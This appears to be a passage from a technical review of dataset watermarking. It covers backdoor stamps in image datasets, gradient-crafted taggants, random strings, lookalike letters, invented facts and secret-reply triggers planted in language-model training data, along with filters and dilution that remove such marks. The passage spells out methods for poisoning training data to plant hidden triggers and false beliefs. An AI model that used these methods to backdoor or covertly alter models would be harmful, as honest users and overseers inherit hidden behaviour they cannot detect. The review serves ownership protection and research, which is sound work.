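*Open-sourced Dataset Protection via Backdoor Watermarking* (2020) was an early proposal to mark a public dataset with a backdoor. In *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022) stamped a pattern on 10% of the images and gave the stamped images one target label. To test a model, they take 100 ordinary images from other classes and check whether adding the stamp raises the model's probability for the target label by more than 0.2.

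On CIFAR-10 and 200 classes from ImageNet, the ASR was 83% to 100%, and ordinary accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The p-values were between 10⁻¹⁸¹ and 10⁻²³ for models trained on the marked data, and about 1 for unmarked models and for marked models tested with the wrong stamp. The evidence was weaker when the model returned only labels and no probabilities, with p-values of up to 0.018.

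The mark doesn't have to work every time. Under a condition derived by Li, Zhu and colleagues, an attack success rate (ASR) of about 38% is enough to pass the test at the 5% significance level if the model never gives ordinary images more than a 10% probability of having the target label.

But the tiny p-values depend on the 0.2 margin. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) object in *Data Taggants* that nobody has proved a model that wasn't trained on the dataset would stay within such a margin. The owner could avoid this problem by drawing the stamp and label at random and ranking that pair against unused pairs.

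#### Harm to honest users

Researchers who properly use a dataset marked this way end up with models that have the same safety hazard as the hospital's red square. *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2022) reduces the danger by giving each stamped image a random label. The model then makes unpredictable mistakes on stamped images, so an attacker can cause errors but can't choose them.

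A tenth of the labels are still wrong, which teaches the model errors and may reveal the mark to a user who compares images with labels. Clean-label marks change only the pixels and leave every label correct. Li, Bai and colleagues designed a clean-label mark and compared it with two older ones. They marked 10% of the images, except in their 50-class ImageNet subset, where the label-consistent method could mark only 2%. For untargeted marks, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of stamped images that the model misclassifies.

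| Mark | Labels | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ASR | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Correct | 92.5% | – | 67.3% | – |
| Stamp with one target label | Changed | 91.5% | 100% | 65.6% | 100% |
| Untargeted | Changed | 90.6% | 92.3% | 62.6% | 82% |
| Label-consistent | Correct | 82.9% | 96% | 62.4% | 30% |
| Sleeper Agent | Correct | 86.1% | 70.6% | 56.9% | 6% |
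| Untargeted | Correct | 87.0% | 89.8% | 59.6% | 74% |

Keeping the labels correct didn't prevent the marks from reducing accuracy for honest users. On CIFAR-10, the clean-label marks lowered accuracy by 5.5 to 9.6 points, while the marks with changed labels lowered it by two points at most.

Untargeted marks are also weaker evidence, because many kinds of disturbance can lower the probability a model assigns to the right label. With the clean-label version on CIFAR-10, a stamp absent from the training data lowered that probability by 0.19 on average, compared with the test's margin of 0.25.

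#### Data taggants

*Data Taggants* does less harm because it alters only 0.1% of the images. Each key is a picture of random noise with a random label, and the owner never puts the noise picture into the dataset. Instead, the owner trains a model and takes real photographs that already have the key's label. They then adjust the pixels so that training on the photographs moves the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the key would. For one key, the owner looks for small changes δⱼ to the photographs xⱼ that maximise

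cos( ∇L(key), Σⱼ ∇L(xⱼ + δⱼ) )

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and the cosine is 1 when the two directions agree. No pixel value changes by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

On ImageNet, ordinary accuracy stayed at 64.2%. The trained models put the right label among their top ten guesses for 87.5% of the keys, compared with an expected 1% for an unmarked model. The paper reports a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰, but this combines four separately trained models, and a claimant usually has only one suspect model. A single model that matched nine of the ten keys would give a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁷, which is still very strong evidence.

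The result depends on how well the owner guesses the other party's training method. Image models usually train on randomly cropped, flipped or recoloured copies of each photograph. When the owner prepared the marks for one set of changes and the other party used another, the match rate fell to 32.5%, or to 15% with the two sets swapped. When the type of network also differed, the rate was between 7.5% and 12.5%, or about one key in ten. An unmarked model would match at least one of ten keys about 10% of the time, so a match rate that low would not prove that the dataset was used.

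### Marks in text

Random strings are the simplest text mark. When Wei and colleagues trained models on 100 million tokens (the word pieces that language models read), marking more than about 200 documents did little to strengthen the evidence further. Longer strings gave stronger evidence because averaging the loss over more characters narrows the spread of scores among the unused strings.

They also tried replacing letters with Unicode characters that look identical, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a". Readers can't see the change, but the model receives different tokens. Random strings from different owners hardly interfere with one another, but these substitutions weaken one another when several owners use them, because the model learns most of the possible substitutions during training.

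Their best evidence from a large model comes from accidental marks, the many cryptographic hashes in the training data of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. These hashes are effectively random strings. The test reliably detected hashes that occurred at least about 90 times among 341 billion tokens, and some of the longest gave extremely strong results with only 12 occurrences.

#### Invented facts

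In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) invent a fact and write many different documents about it. Their main example is Heritage Pie, a dish from Argentina that contains pheasant, okra and papaya. The unused keys are 1,000 versions of the fact with other countries and ingredients. In a training set of 100 million tokens, 256 documents, less than 0.1% of the data, were enough for a significant result.

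The owner can also test for this mark by asking the model questions, which works when a company's service returns only text. A marked model with 7 billion parameters answered questions about the pie correctly 76.5% of the time.

Cui and colleagues suggest hiding the documents in web pages where ordinary visitors won't see them, and argue that only unauthorised scrapers would suffer from the false information. That is true only if the owner gives licensed users a separate clean copy, because otherwise their models would learn the false information too.

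#### Secrets that never appear in the data

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) apply the taggant method to pretraining. They choose a secret prompt and reply at random, then craft other texts that push the model towards giving that reply. They then check whether each token of the reply is among the model's 20 most likely guesses. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, an unmarked model would have about a 1 in 2,500 chance of passing for each token.

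They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens, of which less than 0.005% were marked. With four secret replies of five tokens each, the p-value was about 10⁻⁵⁵. The owner must know the company's tokeniser and train a language model to craft the texts, so the method suits owners with plenty of computing power.

#### Keyed rewriting

An owner can also have a language model rewrite the documents with a slight preference for words that the key selects. A model trained on the result picks up a faint version of that preference. Kirchenbauer and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 131 million tokens, of which 0.05% to 6.3% were marked. At high exposure, a test for the preference perfectly separated models that had trained on the marked documents from those that hadn't. At the lowest exposure, it was close to guessing.

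Ordinary membership inference, which needs no mark, was nearly perfect in most of the same trials. But it relied on resources that an owner rarely has, such as comparable documents that the model was not trained on, or other models trained with and without the data. Fine-tuning on a small set of documents probably also leaves a stronger trace than pretraining does.

The test by Kirchenbauer and colleagues needs the suspect model's predictions for each next token, which many services don't provide. The test that Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) describe in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* needs only the model's written output. They choose 250 random pairs of words and edit the dataset so that the two words in each pair appear together more often. Then they ask the suspect model 20,000 times to write a quiz question, and check whether the words in the chosen pairs appear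 together unusually often compared with all the pairs they could have chosen.

The word-pair method detected 58 of 60 fine-tuned models at the 5% level. The method from *Leave No TRACE* (2025), which looks for keyed word choices where the next word is hard to predict, detected 36. The comparison isn't quite even, because GPT-5 made the word-pair edits, while a much smaller model did the rewriting for the *Leave No TRACE* method.

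### What removes the mark

#### Filtering before training

Companies routinely remove repeated text from their training data, and many marks rely on repetition. Cui and colleagues put three kinds of mark into 10 million tokens and applied three filters. The first removes long passages that occur in more than one document. The second removes documents that are more than 80% similar to another. The third, an attack on marks, looks for phrases with unusual frequency and predictability.

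| Mark | Repeated passages | Similar documents (highest similarity) | Targeted filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string of 10 characters, 10 copies | Passed | Passed (29%) | Caught |
| Identical text of 100 tokens, 25 copies | About half removed | Passed (63%) | Caught |
| 25 different texts about one invented fact | Passed | Passed (48%) | Passed |

The random string passed the first filter only because it was short. That filter detects repeated runs of about 50 tokens, so it would probably catch the 80-character strings that Wei and colleagues used in their larger experiments. Varying the wording of an invented fact avoids this detection, but the model then learns the fact more slowly. A company could remove lookalike letters by converting them all back to ordinary ones.

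The crafted texts in *Winter Soldier* are mostly gibberish, and a standard quality classifier marked every one of them as low quality. A company that used such a filter would remove the mark without looking for it. Image taggants are harder to find. Three detectors of poisoned data flagged 7% to 49% of the taggants, about the same as the 8% to 51% they flagged in the whole dataset.

#### Dilution

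Adding other data also weakens a mark, because the mark then makes up a smaller share of the training data. Wei and colleagues held the number of marked documents at 256 while increasing the rest of the data. A model with 70 million parameters got worse and worse at predicting the secret string, while one with 410 million hardly changed. Cui and colleagues likewise found that a model with 160 million parameters recalled the invented fact less well as the data grew from 100 million to 1 billion tokens.

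Larger models may therefore offset some of the dilution, and the BLOOM results support this. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang report that their word pairs still work when marked text is less than 5% of the fine-tuning data, but an owner's share of a pretraining corpus would usually be far smaller. *Data Taggants* leaves open what happens when somebody trains on only part of the marked dataset or mixes it with others, as a company would probably do with a hospital's photographs.

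#### Later fine-tuning

Both versions of the untargeted image mark still had an ASR above 55% after fine-tuning. For text, Cui and colleagues trained an existing 7-billion-parameter model on another 100 million tokens with 1,000 documents about Heritage Pie. The z-score was −5.4, and anything below −1.7 is significant at the 5% level. After instruction tuning, which teaches the model to respond to requests, the z-score was still −4.6.

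This was a mild test because the model learned about the pie shortly before the tuning, after it had already trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, and the tuning was a single pass over a set of trivia questions. A mark from early in pretraining would have to survive the rest of that training and then a company's much longer tuning. Wei et al. and *Winter Soldier* both leave the effect of later tuning on their marks to future work.
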